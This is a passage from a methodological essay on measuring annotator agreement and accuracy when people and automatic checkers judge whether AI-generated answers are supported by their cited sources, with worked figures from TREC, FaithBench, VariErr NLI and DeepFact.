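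| Document | Useful passages: agreement | Kappa | Supported statements: agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy textbook | 96.7% | 0.93 | 95.4% | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Policy brief | 97.3% | 0.93 | 95.4% | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| *Alice* | 95.3% | 0.89 | 96.1% | 0.75 | 0.95 |

Rehman and colleagues put the lower kappas down to the small number of unsupported statements rather than frequent disagreement, and they conclude that the annotators provide a stable reference. The first part is right, since the annotators disagreed on only 17 of the 383 statements. But the published agreement and kappa figures also make it possible to work out the missing counts, and they are less reassuring. In every document, one annotator flagged all the statements that the other did and then some more:

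| Document | Statements | Flagged by the stricter annotator | Flagged by the other | Agreement on flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy textbook | 131 | 11 | 5 | 0.63 |
| Policy brief | 175 | 15 | 7 | 0.64 |
| *Alice* | 77 | 8 | 5 | 0.77 |

The annotators seem to have applied different standards rather than made random mistakes, since one annotator's flags always included all of the other's. For the anatomy textbook, one would report that 8.4% of statements were unsupported and the other 3.8%. A reader who saw only the 95% agreement and the AC1 of 0.95 would not expect a twofold difference.

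The study's annotators judged whether the passages supported each statement in a set of reference answers. For *Alice*, one annotator passed all 30 statements and the other flagged one. They agreed on 29 of the 30, but kappa is exactly 0, whichever statement the second annotator flagged. If both had passed everything, kappa would be undefined because chance agreement would be 100%.

Agreement was lower in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026), which tested an Icelandic service that answers questions about the European Union. Five reviewers with a background in European affairs judged 449 answers, and more than one person reviewed 82 of them. Reviewers agreed 73.5% of the time on whether an answer was free of hallucinations. Fleiss' kappa was −0.21, alpha was −0.14 and AC1 was 0.66.

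Einarsson and colleagues call this the kappa paradox and rely on AC1. Prevalence explains part of the result, but the figures also imply that about 13% of verdicts were fails and that almost no answer received two. If reviewers had failed 13% of answers at random, they would have agreed about 77% of the time, slightly more than they did. The negative kappa means little, since chance would produce only one or two joint fails among 82 answers. But these data provide no evidence that two reviewers could find the same hallucination, while an AC1 of 0.66 suggests that they could.

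Two other questions from the same study show how the choice of coefficient can change a conclusion. Reviewers agreed equally often, 75.6% of the time, on whether an answer was factually accurate and on whether its sources were relevant. They were more consistent about sources when measured by kappa (0.49 against 0.31), but more consistent about accuracy when measured by AC1 (0.61 against 0.53).

*The Coverage Illusion* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) also reports near-chance agreement on faithfulness, for answers from the Danish National Encyclopedia's live question-answering service. Three annotators rated 100 answers on a scale from 1 to 5. Alpha was 0.50 for relevance and 0.60 for the quality of the retrieved documents, but 0.01 for faithfulness, which had a mean rating of 4.78.

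Hussain and Nielbo argue that this is an artefact of a ceiling effect, and that even perfectly consistent annotators would get an alpha near 0 if almost every answer had the same rating. But if three people all gave a 3 to the same two answers and a 5 to the other 98, alpha would be 1. It is near 0 only when ratings of the same answer differ about as much as ratings of different answers. When almost all ratings are the same, a few disagreements can lower alpha a lot, but there must be some disagreements. The lower ratings also may not have been very rare. If every deduction had been one point, 66 of the 300 ratings would have been 4s.

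The annotators' average ratings correlated at 0.59 with those of an LLM judge, which would be surprising if the ratings were only noise. Perhaps one annotator was consistently harsher than the others, which would lower alpha but not necessarily make the average unreliable. The paper doesn't give the individual ratings needed to check this.

Software that checks citations shows the same pattern as people. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran three automatic checkers on 300 cited sentences from AI systems that summarise scientific literature. The checkers were AttrScore, a small model trained to judge attribution; DeBERTa, a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another; and GPT-4o, used as an LLM judge. The counts in the last column are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

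| Pair | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Agreement on support | Agreement on flags | Flags by each, and shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore and DeBERTa | 84% | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.27 | 13 and 53, 9 shared |
| AttrScore and GPT-4o | 92% | 0.26 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.30 | 13 and 20, 5 shared |
| DeBERTa and GPT-4o | 83% | 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 53 and 20, 11 shared |

Goo and colleagues conclude that the checkers agree on what is supported but not on what to flag, so no single list of flags is trustworthy. The counts show two kinds of disagreement. DeBERTa flags far more sentences than AttrScore, including 9 of the 13 that AttrScore flags, so those two differ mostly in strictness. AttrScore and GPT-4o flag similar numbers of sentences but mostly different ones. Changing how strict the checkers are might bring DeBERTa and AttrScore closer to agreement, but it wouldn't do much for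 AttrScore and GPT-4o. Flag rates are therefore worth reporting for both pairs, and for human annotators too.

### From claims to whole answers

Agreement on claims can be a poor guide to agreement on answers. Suppose two annotators judge answers in which every claim is supported, and each wrongly flags 2% of claims at random. They agree on 96% of claims. Under the all-or-nothing rule, as calculated earlier, each of them passes a 20-claim answer with probability 0.668. Both pass it or both fail it with probability

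0.668² + 0.332² ≈ 0.56

Suppose two annotators each wrongly reject 2% of supported claims, independently of each other, and pass an answer only if they accept every claim. They would agree on only 56% of fully supported answers with 20 claims, and on 83% of those with 5 claims. Kappa is 0 for both claims and answers because their mistakes are independent, but AC1 falls from 0.96 for claims to 0.20 for 20-claim answers. If they reported the share of supported claims instead, their scores would be within 5 percentage points of each other for about 92% of the 20-claim answers.

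Real sets also contain unsupported claims. If 5% of claims are unsupported and each annotator also misses 30% of those, two annotators agree on 94% of claims and 69% of 20-claim answers, and kappa is 0.43 for claims and 0.31 for answers. These figures again assume that annotators make errors independently. Annotators who misread the same difficult sentence would agree more often without being more accurate.

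The strict rule can also make agreement look better than it is. Suppose an answer has five unsupported claims, and two annotators, working independently, each have a 70% chance of catching any one of them. They give the same verdict on a given claim only 58% of the time, but each fails the answer more than 99% of the time. They would nearly always agree that the answer fails, while often disagreeing about which claims are unsupported. That disagreement matters if someone will use the flags to correct the answer, but not if the only question is whether it passes.

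A study that scores whole answers therefore needs to measure agreement on both answers and individual claims. Agreement on answers shows how much the published pass rate depends on who the annotators were, and agreement on claims helps explain that dependence.

### Thresholds are conventions

Researchers often translate coefficients into words with a scale that Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed in 1977:

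| Kappa | Landis and Koch's label |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1 | Almost perfect |

Landis and Koch admitted that the divisions were arbitrary. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a guide for medical researchers, prints them next to a version by the statistician Douglas Altman, in which values below 0.20 are "poor" and values above 0.80 are "very good". It describes the table as "only a guide". Klaus Krippendorff, who worked on media content analysis, suggested relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions from data between 0.667 and 0.80. His limits are stricter, but they are also based on experience and judgement rather than a calculation of how much harm a given level of disagreement causes.

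Applying any of these scales to AC1 is a mistake. The mostly supported set would have "slight" agreement by kappa and "almost perfect" agreement by AC1. Vach and Gerke warn against using Landis and Koch's labels for AC1, although Einarsson and colleagues refer to that scale in a study where AC1 is the main measure.

Whether a given kappa is good enough can depend on the study's design, because the design affects how disagreement between annotators changes the result. If the two annotators in the ragR study had each judged a different AI system's answers about anatomy, one system could have appeared to make twice as many unsupported statements only because the stricter annotator judged it. If both annotators had judged both systems, the difference in strictness would have affected the two scores more equally, and the comparison might still have been useful.

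### Small samples

Many studies have a second person check only part of the data. In *From Judgments to Issues* (Piccioli, Santin and colleagues, 2026), two experts with doctorates in tax law annotated 50 Italian court judgments, 20 of which both experts read. The experts extracted legal issues and references rather than judging support, but a small overlap makes estimates of agreement imprecise in either task. If two people agreed on 19 of 20 independent items, the 95% confidence interval for their agreement would run from about 76% to 99%.

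Kappa is even less certain when errors are rare. In the mostly supported set, a common approximation gives a 95% interval from −0.19 to 0.56, so the data are compatible with both no agreement beyond chance and fairly good agreement. The mixed set also has 100 claims, but its interval is narrower, from 0.76 to 0.96. In the mostly supported set, one different verdict from B could have doubled kappa to 0.37, if B had also flagged a claim that only A flagged, or lowered it to −0.04, if B had passed the one claim that both flagged.

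The number of flagged claims therefore matters more than the total. With 1,000 claims in the same proportions, the interval would narrow to between 0.07 and 0.30. Cicchetti and Fleiss, in *Comparison of the Null Distributions of Weighted Kappa*, found that weighted kappa needs at least 20 to 100 cases, depending on the number of labels. That is a minimum for using the statistic, and it doesn't guarantee a narrow interval when one label is rare.

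Researchers can get more flags from the same amount of work by giving the second annotator a sample with a larger share of claims that the first annotator flagged. Errors will then be more common in the sample than in the full data, which changes every agreement coefficient, so researchers need to weight the claims back to their original proportions. They also need to include claims that the first annotator passed, to find errors that the first annotator missed.

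Software can produce confidence intervals that are too narrow or wrong. Gwet's *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa* shows that researchers often build these intervals with a standard variance formula for Fleiss' kappa that isn't valid for that purpose. Another common mistake is to treat 20 claims from one answer as independent evidence, when they share a question, a writer and often a source. A bootstrap that resamples whole answers avoids this. It repeatedly draws answers at random with replacement, recalculates the coefficient each time, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. When Goo and colleagues bootstrapped their agreement on flags, the interval for AttrScore and GPT-4o was 0.08 to 0.50, even with 300 sentences.

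### What a study should report

A paper doesn't need every coefficient, but it should give readers enough information to judge whether the disagreement affects its conclusions:

- The number of claims with each combination of verdicts, counted before any discussion between annotators. With more than two annotators, a table for each pair can go in an appendix.
- How often each annotator flagged a claim, and how often each abstained.
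- Agreement on passed and flagged claims separately, along with at least one chance-corrected coefficient. The paper should name the exact version and any weights.
- Agreement on whole answers if the study uses the all-or-nothing rule, calculated from each person's own claim verdicts.
- How many claims and answers had more than one annotator, and how the researchers chose them.
- Confidence intervals that allow for several claims coming from the same answer.

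The counts are the most important item, and there are only four of them for two annotators and two labels. A reader can use them to calculate all the coefficients above and to see whether one annotator was stricter or the two flagged different claims.

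## Why annotators disagree

The counts show how often two annotators differ and whether one is stricter, but finding out why they differ requires rereading the claims they disagreed on. Researchers who have done this found careless mistakes, sentences with two meanings, and questions the guidelines didn't answer. Annotators can correct a mistake by checking the source again, but that won't clarify a vague rule.

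### Mistakes, judgement calls and gaps in the rules

The simplest reason annotators disagree is that one of them misses a line in the source. One answer from TREC's 2024 RAG track said Taylor Swift's romance with Joe Jonas was age-appropriate because both were 19. The cited passage gives both ages and calls the romance "perfectly age-appropriate", but the human assessor judged that it gave no support. Thakur and colleagues found other cases where assessors missed evidence in the middle or at the end of a passage, even though TREC's passages are fairly short. Annotators have many more chances to miss something when the source is a whole web page.

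Some groups of annotators miss far more errors than others. Before their main study of story summaries, Subbiah and colleagues had four workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk and four from Upwork judge whether summaries were faithful. The Mechanical Turk workers passed 97% of the summaries and the Upwork workers passed 64%, while the researchers themselves passed about half. Differences in taste can't plausibly explain a gap that wide.

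Annotators can also make the opposite mistake and accept a claim because they remember it as true. Another TREC answer stated that Swift dated Harry Styles soon after her breakup with Conor Kennedy. The assessor marked this as fully supported, although the cited passage doesn't support it. Thakur and colleagues suspect that assessors sometimes relied on what they already knew about the topic.

Other disagreements are about the boundary between adjacent labels. A third sentence described Swift as having become "less naive and more discerning in her romantic choices". The passage quotes a source calling her "way less naive" but doesn't mention her romantic choices. The assessor labelled the sentence as having no support, while GPT-4o labelled it as having partial support. Partial support fits the track's definitions better because the passage supports one element of the sentence, but the assessor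 may have thought that element too small to count.

Annotators also differ in how much inference they allow. One answer called Taylor Swift's relationship with the 17-year-old Taylor Lautner controversial because of the age difference, and cited a writer who thought it might have been illegal in many states. The assessor accepted this as full support, and Thakur and colleagues agreed. A strict reader could defend GPT-4o's label of partial support, because one writer's remark doesn't show that there was a controversy.

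Some inferences need outside knowledge. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo et al., 2025) gives the example of a summary that credits the golfer Jack Nicklaus with six wins at the Masters Tournament. The article mentions only that he collected six green jackets. A golf fan knows that the Masters winner receives a green jacket and considers the claim fully supported, while readers without that knowledge don't.

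A claim can also have two meanings. In another summary from the same collection, a factory moved "due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The article dates the protests to 2007 but doesn't date the move, so it supports the sentence only if "in 2007" refers to the protests and not to the move.

Finally, the guidelines may leave a question open, so that two people answer it differently without either making a mistake. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives an example from a different task, labelling names in a text, where annotators could label "Berlin" in "Berlin decided" as a place or an organisation unless the instructions cover cities that stand for governments. Faithfulness guidelines can similarly leave open whether a source on the right topic is enough. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), a study of legal citations, settled this by telling annotators to look for support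 for the legal proposition and not just a relevant subject.

Even clear rules can give the same sentence opposite labels. *Where did you get that?* (2025), a study of summaries, counts a statement as supported if the source backs "some or all" of it. The tamorvil sentence would pass under that rule and fail under the stricter ones, so combining labels from both kinds of study would create disagreements due to the rules rather than the annotators.

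Seo and colleagues sorted the 159 items they considered ambiguous by main cause. In 38%, the document was incomplete or indirect. For example, one mentioned only "Richardson" when the claim named the photographer Terry Richardson. Another 30% depended on how wording was interpreted, such as whether "It was a joke, and no offense was meant" is an apology. Outside knowledge accounted for 20% and numerical precision for 10%. Some of these items are ambiguous only because no rule had been written for them. For example, one claim gave the average American man's weight as "around 198 pounds" when the source had 197.9, which counts as supported under the "according to" test.

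These proportions depend on the task. According to *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, an earlier study of offensive language found that subjectivity was the main cause of disagreement. Judging support leaves less room for personal taste, because both annotators work from the same document.

### Human and model verdicts at TREC

The largest comparison of human and model verdicts on cited answers comes from the same TREC track. Thakur and colleagues collected 10,907 verdicts from NIST assessors on 45 submissions covering 36 topics. Each verdict was on one sentence and the first passage it cited, and GPT-4o judged the same pairs. The assessors judged 22 topics without seeing GPT-4o's labels. For the other 14, they saw its label before choosing their own, a procedure known as post-editing.

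| Verdicts of assessor and GPT-4o | From scratch (6,742 pairs) | Post-editing (4,165 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Same label | 56.0% | 72.1% |
| One partial, the other none | 17.9% | 10.3% |
| One partial, the other full | 18.7% | 10.1% |
| One full, the other none | 7.4% | 7.6% |

When people labeled pairs from scratch, they chose "no support" for 2,338 pairs, while GPT-4o chose it for 1,211. GPT-4o often chose "partial support" instead, sometimes because a passage shared the sentence's theme but didn't support any of it. The gap was smaller with post-editing, where people chose "no support" for 1,277 pairs and GPT-4o for 790. Cohen's kappa between people and GPT-4o, calculated from the published percentages, is about 0.34 from scratch and 0.57 with post-editing.

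When assessors could see the model's label, there were far fewer disagreements involving partial support, but just as many between full and no support. Perhaps assessors accepted the label when they were unsure and overruled it when they thought it was plainly wrong. The two conditions used different topics, though, so the label may not explain the difference. Higher agreement also doesn't mean the verdicts were more accurate, because an assessor who has seen the model's label is no longer judging independently.

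Much of the disagreement cancelled out when Thakur and colleagues ranked whole systems. When people labelled from scratch, the rankings by weighted precision had a Kendall's tau of 0.88, meaning that people and GPT-4o put about 94% of pairs of systems in the same order. With post-editing, tau was lower, at 0.79, even though agreement on individual sentences was higher, possibly because there were fewer topics. A team can therefore tolerate a lot of disagreement if it only wants to know which system is better, but not if it wants to know whether a particular answer is safe.

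### Judging the disputed pairs again

Thakur and colleagues then drew about 15 disagreements at random from each topic, 537 pairs in all, and had an independent person judge them from scratch. *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025), a shorter version of the study, calls this person an expert.

| Independent judge compared with | From scratch: same label | Kappa | Post-editing: same label | Kappa |
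|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51% | 0.29 | 52% | 0.27 |
| First assessor | 31% | −0.03 | 37% | 0.07 |

The independent judge agreed with the model more often than with the first assessor in both the from-scratch and post-editing conditions. The judge agreed with neither in 18% of the from-scratch disputes and 11% of the post-editing disputes.

These figures cover only pairs on which GPT-4o and the assessor disagreed, so they don't measure how often both made the same mistake. They do allow a rough estimate of how much more often a third person would agree with GPT-4o than with the assessor across all pairs. Where the two had agreed, a third person must agree with both or neither, so GPT-4o's lead comes entirely from the disputed pairs. When assessors judged from scratch, 44% of pairs were disputed, and GPT-4o led by 20 percentage points on those, or about 9 points across all pairs.

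Relying on one judge is a bigger problem. This person rated 50% of the disputed pairs as full support, whereas the first assessors had rated 47% as no support. A lenient judge will agree with GPT-4o more often, because GPT-4o's ratings were usually more lenient. Someone who marked every from-scratch dispute as full support, without reading anything, would have matched GPT-4o on 36% of them and the first assessor on 24%. Part of GPT-4o's lead may therefore come from sharing the judge's lenient standard rather than from rating support more accurately.

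A second model, Llama 3.1 405B, agreed with GPT-4o even more. Its kappa on the from-scratch disputes was 0.60, compared with −0.20 for the first assessors. This is weak confirmation, because two language models given the same instructions may well make the same mistakes. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, and newer models may make fewer errors or different ones.

Some of the corrections are debatable. One answer mentioned "some partners reportedly taking advantage of her naivety", but the excerpt from the cited passage reports this of only one partner, John Mayer. GPT-4o chose partial support, which Thakur and colleagues count as a mistake. The study gives good reason to doubt a single human verdict on a difficult pair, but weaker evidence that GPT-4o's verdict was right.

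### Telling mistakes from legitimate differences

One way to separate the two is to ask annotators for their reasons and let them reconsider. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) did this in *VariErr NLI* for natural language inference, in which people decide whether one short text follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The task is close to judging whether a source (the second text) supports a claim (the first), but the study didn't involve cited answers.

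Weber-Genzel and colleagues had four annotators label 500 items, choosing one or more labels for each and writing a sentence to justify each label. At least a month later, each annotator saw all 1,933 reasons without names, including their own, and marked whether each one made sense for its label. A label counted as an error if everyone who had chosen it now rejected their own reasons for it.

In one item, the source put the price of newspaper preprints "as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the claim was that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose "follows" and another chose "contradicts", but both later withdrew their labels. This left "neither", because the source gives only the lowest price. But two other annotators still accepted the reason for "contradicts" after the annotator who wrote it had rejected it, so even this answer isn't fully settled.

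Krippendorff's alpha was 0.35 for the original labels. Removing labels that annotators had assigned but later rejected raised it to 0.50, and keeping only labels that most of the other annotators accepted raised it to 0.69. Some of this rise is automatic, since the procedure discards unpopular labels. Annotators still differed after withdrawing their own mistakes, with an average of 1.5 labels per item.

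Weber-Genzel and colleagues report that annotators admitted an error in 37.6% of items, but they seem to have counted every item with a withdrawn reason. By their definition, only 129 labels were errors, so at most 26% of items had one. Both rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary data, because the items came from a set on which earlier annotators had disagreed. The method also depends on annotators recognising their mistakes. Some may have kept a wrong verdict, or changed a defensible one after reading other people's reasons.

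*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) applies a statistical model to repeated verdicts from the same people to separate the difficulty of an item from lasting differences between annotators. A researcher can adjust for an annotator who is always stricter, but any group will disagree on a hard item.

In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) looked for labeling mistakes in four datasets on whether one text is consistent with another. They took 160 items from each dataset, and two of the researchers relabeled those where a group of language models disagreed with the original label, without seeing earlier verdicts. They found wrong labels on 6% to 21% of items, including 17% in the BBC summaries that Maynez and colleagues had collected. One dataset had marked "She is the nominee in 2016" as inconsistent with a text that names Hillary Clinton as the Democratic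 nominee that year.

The true error rates could be higher, because nobody reviewed items where the models agreed with the label. But the researchers sided with the models in only 28% to 62% of the disagreements, depending on the dataset, so a disagreement is a reason to recheck a label but doesn't prove it wrong.

### Labels for doubtful cases

Annotators can also record doubt directly. In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) had people mark problems in 660 summaries from ten models. Annotators could label content "unwanted" if it was clearly at fault, "benign" if it was unsupported but acceptable because common sense or general knowledge backs it, or "questionable" if people might disagree about it.

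Alpha, the measure of agreement, was 0.748 for the clearly consistent and unwanted categories alone. It fell to 0.679 when benign cases counted as consistent, and to 0.58 when questionable cases formed a third category. Adding a label for doubt lowered measured agreement without making the data worse, because annotators would otherwise have had to guess, and some of their guesses would have matched.

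Whether these cases count as errors can change a model's score and rank. GPT-4o's error rate was 39% when only unwanted content counted, 52% when questionable content also counted, and 66% when benign content did too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked fourth of the ten models by the first measure but tied for seventh by the last, because it often added benign information. These rates are far higher than in ordinary use because the summaries were chosen from those on which automatic checkers disagreed.

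Ding and colleagues argue that "benign" and "questionable" are too vague to apply consistently, and replace them with two narrower labels. A sentence is "out-dependent" if it follows from the document only with outside knowledge, and the annotator has to link to a reliable page with that knowledge. A sentence is "ambiguous" if different readings lead to different verdicts, and the annotator records all of them. On average, about 9% of sentences were out-dependent.

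With these labels, annotators look for evidence instead of relying on a feeling about what readers would accept. They still need some judgement, because Ding and colleagues treat knowledge of the language as part of the document. An annotator has to decide, for example, whether knowing that "the Red Devils" means Manchester United is knowledge of English or of football.

### One correct verdict or several

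The case for a single verdict is that whether a document supports a claim depends on the two texts and a stated rule. If the source gives only "1904", an annotator who accepts "late 1904" under a strict guideline is wrong, however many people agree. Keeping every verdict would treat such mistakes as opinions, and the *VariErr NLI* annotators withdrew many of their own labels. Someone deciding whether to publish an answer also needs a yes or a no.

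*From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) argues instead that disagreement in natural language inference can be a sign of several valid interpretations, and that researchers should model it rather than resolve it. This would also be useful for cited answers. If half of careful readers think the source supports a sentence and half don't, a writer who sees that split can fix the sentence, but a majority label would hide it.

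Annotators should settle on a single verdict when one of them missed a line in the source or judged from memory, or when a clear rule can resolve the disagreement. When a sentence really has two readings, forcing a single verdict makes the score look more certain than it is. A study can instead calculate its score twice, counting doubtful claims first as supported and then as unsupported. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the two scores can differ greatly. If 5% of sentences lack support and another 9% are doubtful, and both kinds are spread at random, the pass rate for ten-sentence answers is 60% in the first case and 22% in the second.

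Leaving out doubtful items avoids having to decide how to count them, but it makes the test easier. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) excluded 151 doubtful summaries out of 750 when they used *FaithBench* to score automatic checkers. The results show how well checkers handle clear cases, but a checker in real use will also meet doubtful ones.

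### What the remedies do

Most teams begin by training annotators, but there is little evidence of how much this helps. Bao and colleagues found in a pilot on 30 summaries that many annotators didn't know the terms used in European sports. They removed the affected items, which should raise agreement but leaves a type of text untested. Ding and colleagues made annotators pass a quiz on difficult cases, and NIST trained the TREC assessors, who still overlooked plain statements. None of these studies compared trained and untrained people on the same items. The gap between Mechanical Turk and Upwork workers suggests that choosing the right people may matter more than training them.

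Clearer rules help when they settle a question that annotators were answering differently. Their effect on measured agreement also depends on the number of labels. If partial and no support count as one category at TREC, agreement on judgments made from scratch rises from 56% to 74% without any change in the verdicts. A rule can also lead annotators to agree on the wrong verdict. Annotators who count "some or all" as support will seldom disagree about the tamorvil sentence, but they will pass an unsupported claim about its side effects. Ding and colleagues used a decision tree, and their software rejected any label that didn't fit the annotator's answers. This prevents some mistakes, but annotators can still miss a line in the source.

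Nahum and colleagues describe two ways to combine annotators' verdicts: failing an item if a majority flags it, or failing it if anyone does. A majority vote removes isolated mistakes. Both methods can be applied to three independent annotators with the same error rates as in the earlier examples, 2% false flags and 30% missed errors.

| Rule for three annotators | Supported claims flagged | Unsupported claims missed | Fully supported 20-claim answers that pass |
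|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator alone | 2% | 30% | 67% |
| Majority | 0.1% | 22% | 98% |
| Any flag | 6% | 3% | 30% |

Majority voting nearly eliminates false alarms but still misses more than a fifth of the unsupported claims. Treating a claim as unsupported if any annotator flags it misses very few but raises many more false alarms. If annotators tend to overlook the same claims, both rules will miss more than the table shows. The choice of rule also affects existing datasets. When scoring checkers, Bao and colleagues gave each summary the worst label from any annotator, while Tamber and colleagues used the worst label that a majority had given.

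More voters don't necessarily help. Weber-Genzel and colleagues compared ways of identifying the labels that annotators later withdrew. On a measure where random guessing scores 14.7, the votes of 100 crowd workers scored 32.5, and the other annotators' judgements of the reasons given for the labels scored 46.5. The comparison favours the small group, because its members had all read the same reasons before deciding what to withdraw. Still, it suggests that a few people who examine the reasons can be more useful than a crowd that only votes.

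Discussion raises agreement the most, but agreement reached this way is weak evidence of reliability. In *FaithBench*, alpha was as low as 0 before annotators talked and much higher afterwards, even though Bao and colleagues encouraged them to keep their original judgments if they were confident. In Subbiah and colleagues' study, three researchers initially agreed on only 46% of summaries, then discussed the rest until they all agreed.

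Some evidence suggests that discussion improves accuracy, since the researchers who used it found more errors than the sentence-by-sentence annotators did. However, the reference labels treated every error that either group reported as real, so the comparison couldn't detect false alarms. A confident annotator can also persuade a correct one to switch to the wrong label. Exchanging anonymous written reasons, as in *VariErr NLI*, reduces that risk.

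When a senior adjudicator settles every dispute, the final labels show no disagreement, but their accuracy depends on one person's standard. If TREC's independent judge had decided all the from-scratch disputes and rated half of them fully supported, the share of sentences with full support would have risen from 41% to about 52%. A second adjudicator should therefore judge some of the same disputes independently. The adjudicators should also review a sample of claims on which the first annotators agreed, since both annotators may have missed the same error.

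## How often expert verdicts are right

Claims that two annotators both passed are worth reviewing because annotators who overlook the same errors can agree perfectly, however many errors they miss. Agreement sets only an upper limit on accuracy. If two annotators agree on a share A of claims, their average accuracy can't be higher than (1 + A)/2, which is 95% when A is 90%.

A second expert may also go along with the first. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in which annotators slightly outside their own specialty often deferred to the main annotator, which raised agreement without making the verdicts more accurate. People who worked on training language models were slower and made more mistakes on a report about RAG, and vice versa.

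### Hiding items with known answers

A direct test of accuracy is to hide claims with known verdicts among the others and see how the annotator judges them. Sensitivity is the share of unsupported claims the annotator flags, and specificity is the share of supported claims the annotator passes. The test needs both kinds of claim, since an annotator who flags everything would get a perfect score on a set of only unsupported claims.

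Unsupported items are fairly easy to make. A researcher can change "412 adults" to "421 adults" in a supported sentence, such as the one about tamorvil, and check only that the change made the sentence wrong. For a supported item, someone has to confirm every element of the sentence.

Planted errors need checking too, because a perfect annotator will appear to miss any that aren't real errors. For *FLAWS* (2025), language models inserted errors into scientific papers, and human reviewers accepted 53 of 59 insertions by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 57 of 59 by GPT-5 as real errors.

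Planted errors may also differ from the ones that systems make on their own. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 100 errors planted in ten papers, and acknowledges that it is unknown how well its results carry over to natural errors. All the AI reviewers struggled with errors of omission, a weakness that a test made only of altered numbers would not reveal. The study also couldn't measure false alarms, because that would have required experts to check each problem the reviewers reported.

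### The DeepFact experiment

Huang and colleagues used hidden items to test experts on "deep research" reports, long documents that AI agents write after searching the web. The experts were PhD students in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management. Each had published as first author and reviewed papers in their field. The researchers preferred students to professors because senior people in their pilot were less attuned to fine details.

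Each expert wrote six research questions in an area where they had published. Three AI systems from OpenAI, Google and an open-source project answered them, and the expert chose the report from each system that they felt most confident checking. The experts then judged about 40 claims per report. Huang and colleagues selected claims that mattered to the report's argument, and favoured those that an automatic checker had flagged as doubtful.

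About a quarter of the items were hidden tests. Most were sentences from the reports with an error added, modelled on mistakes that AI systems had made in the pilot. These are three of them:

- A sentence credited one finding about antibiotic resistance to a 2025 paper and another to a 2012 paper. The altered version swapped the two papers.
- A resistance gene occurred in about one bacterial cell in 1,000. The altered version had one in 300.
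- Persistence was among the factors associated with better listening scores in a language course. The altered version made it the main factor.

The supported items were cited claims with a narrow scope, such as a single statistic. A language model and then a person checked each one against its source. The experts gave the right verdict on only 60.8% of the hidden test items. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because they knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

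### Reviewing a checker's arguments

Huang and colleagues then had the experts review the work of three AI checkers, one after another. When a checker's verdict differed from the current label, the expert compared the checker's reasons with the existing ones and changed the label only if the checker's were stronger. The experts didn't know how good each checker was, and were warned that both sides could be wrong. The researchers call this procedure Audit-then-Score, because they score a checker only after the expert has settled its disagreements with the labels.

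The first checker was SmolAgents, a general-purpose agent. The other two were versions of DeepFact-Eval, which the team built for this task. DeepFact-Eval searches for relevant documents, summarises them, and asks follow-up questions about details the summaries leave out.

| Round | Checker | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time | Accuracy on hidden items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 621 | 65.5% | 60.8% |
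| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 361 | 21.1% | 80.4% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 247 | 7.7% | 85.3% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 182 | 5.7% | 90.9% |

The paper also gives a breakdown of who corrected or misled whom. Its percentages match the first review round, and with 143 hidden items they convert to these counts:

| Expert alone | Checker | Expert after review | Share | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
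| Right | Right | Right | 44.8% | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 22.4% | 32 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5.6% | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 13.3% | 19 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2.8% | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% | 16 |

The experts and the checker disagreed on 63 items, and the experts' final verdicts were right on 51 of them. Always accepting the checker's verdict would have got 40 right and never accepting it would have got 23, so the experts didn't just copy the checker.

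Agreement is a poor guide to accuracy, as the last row shows. The expert and the checker agreed on 80 items, but both were wrong on 16 of them (20%). None of these errors was corrected in that round because the procedure sends only disagreements back to the expert. They can only be found later, when a better checker disagrees with the expert.

### What the 60.8% means

Of the 143 hidden items, 120 were unsupported. Someone who marked every item "unsupported" without reading it would therefore have scored 83.9%, better than the experts did alone or after the first review.

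This doesn't make the experts worse than useless, because they didn't know the mix and most of the other claims they saw were supported. But 60.8% is a poor guide to their accuracy on ordinary claims. By the final labels, 27% of the claims without a planted error were unsupported. If the experts had passed all 23 supported hidden items and caught 64 of the 120 errors, they would have scored 60.8% on the test but about 87% on claims with that ordinary mix. If they had wrongly flagged many supported items, their accuracy on ordinary claims would have been much lower.

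The number of missed errors is more informative. The experts got 87 hidden items right, and at most 23 of those were supported, so they caught between 64 and 87 of the planted errors, a sensitivity of 53% to 73%. This assumes that "inconclusive" and "contradictory" both counted as unsupported, as in the paper's other results. Even at 73%, specialists who had chosen the reports themselves missed more than a quarter of the errors.

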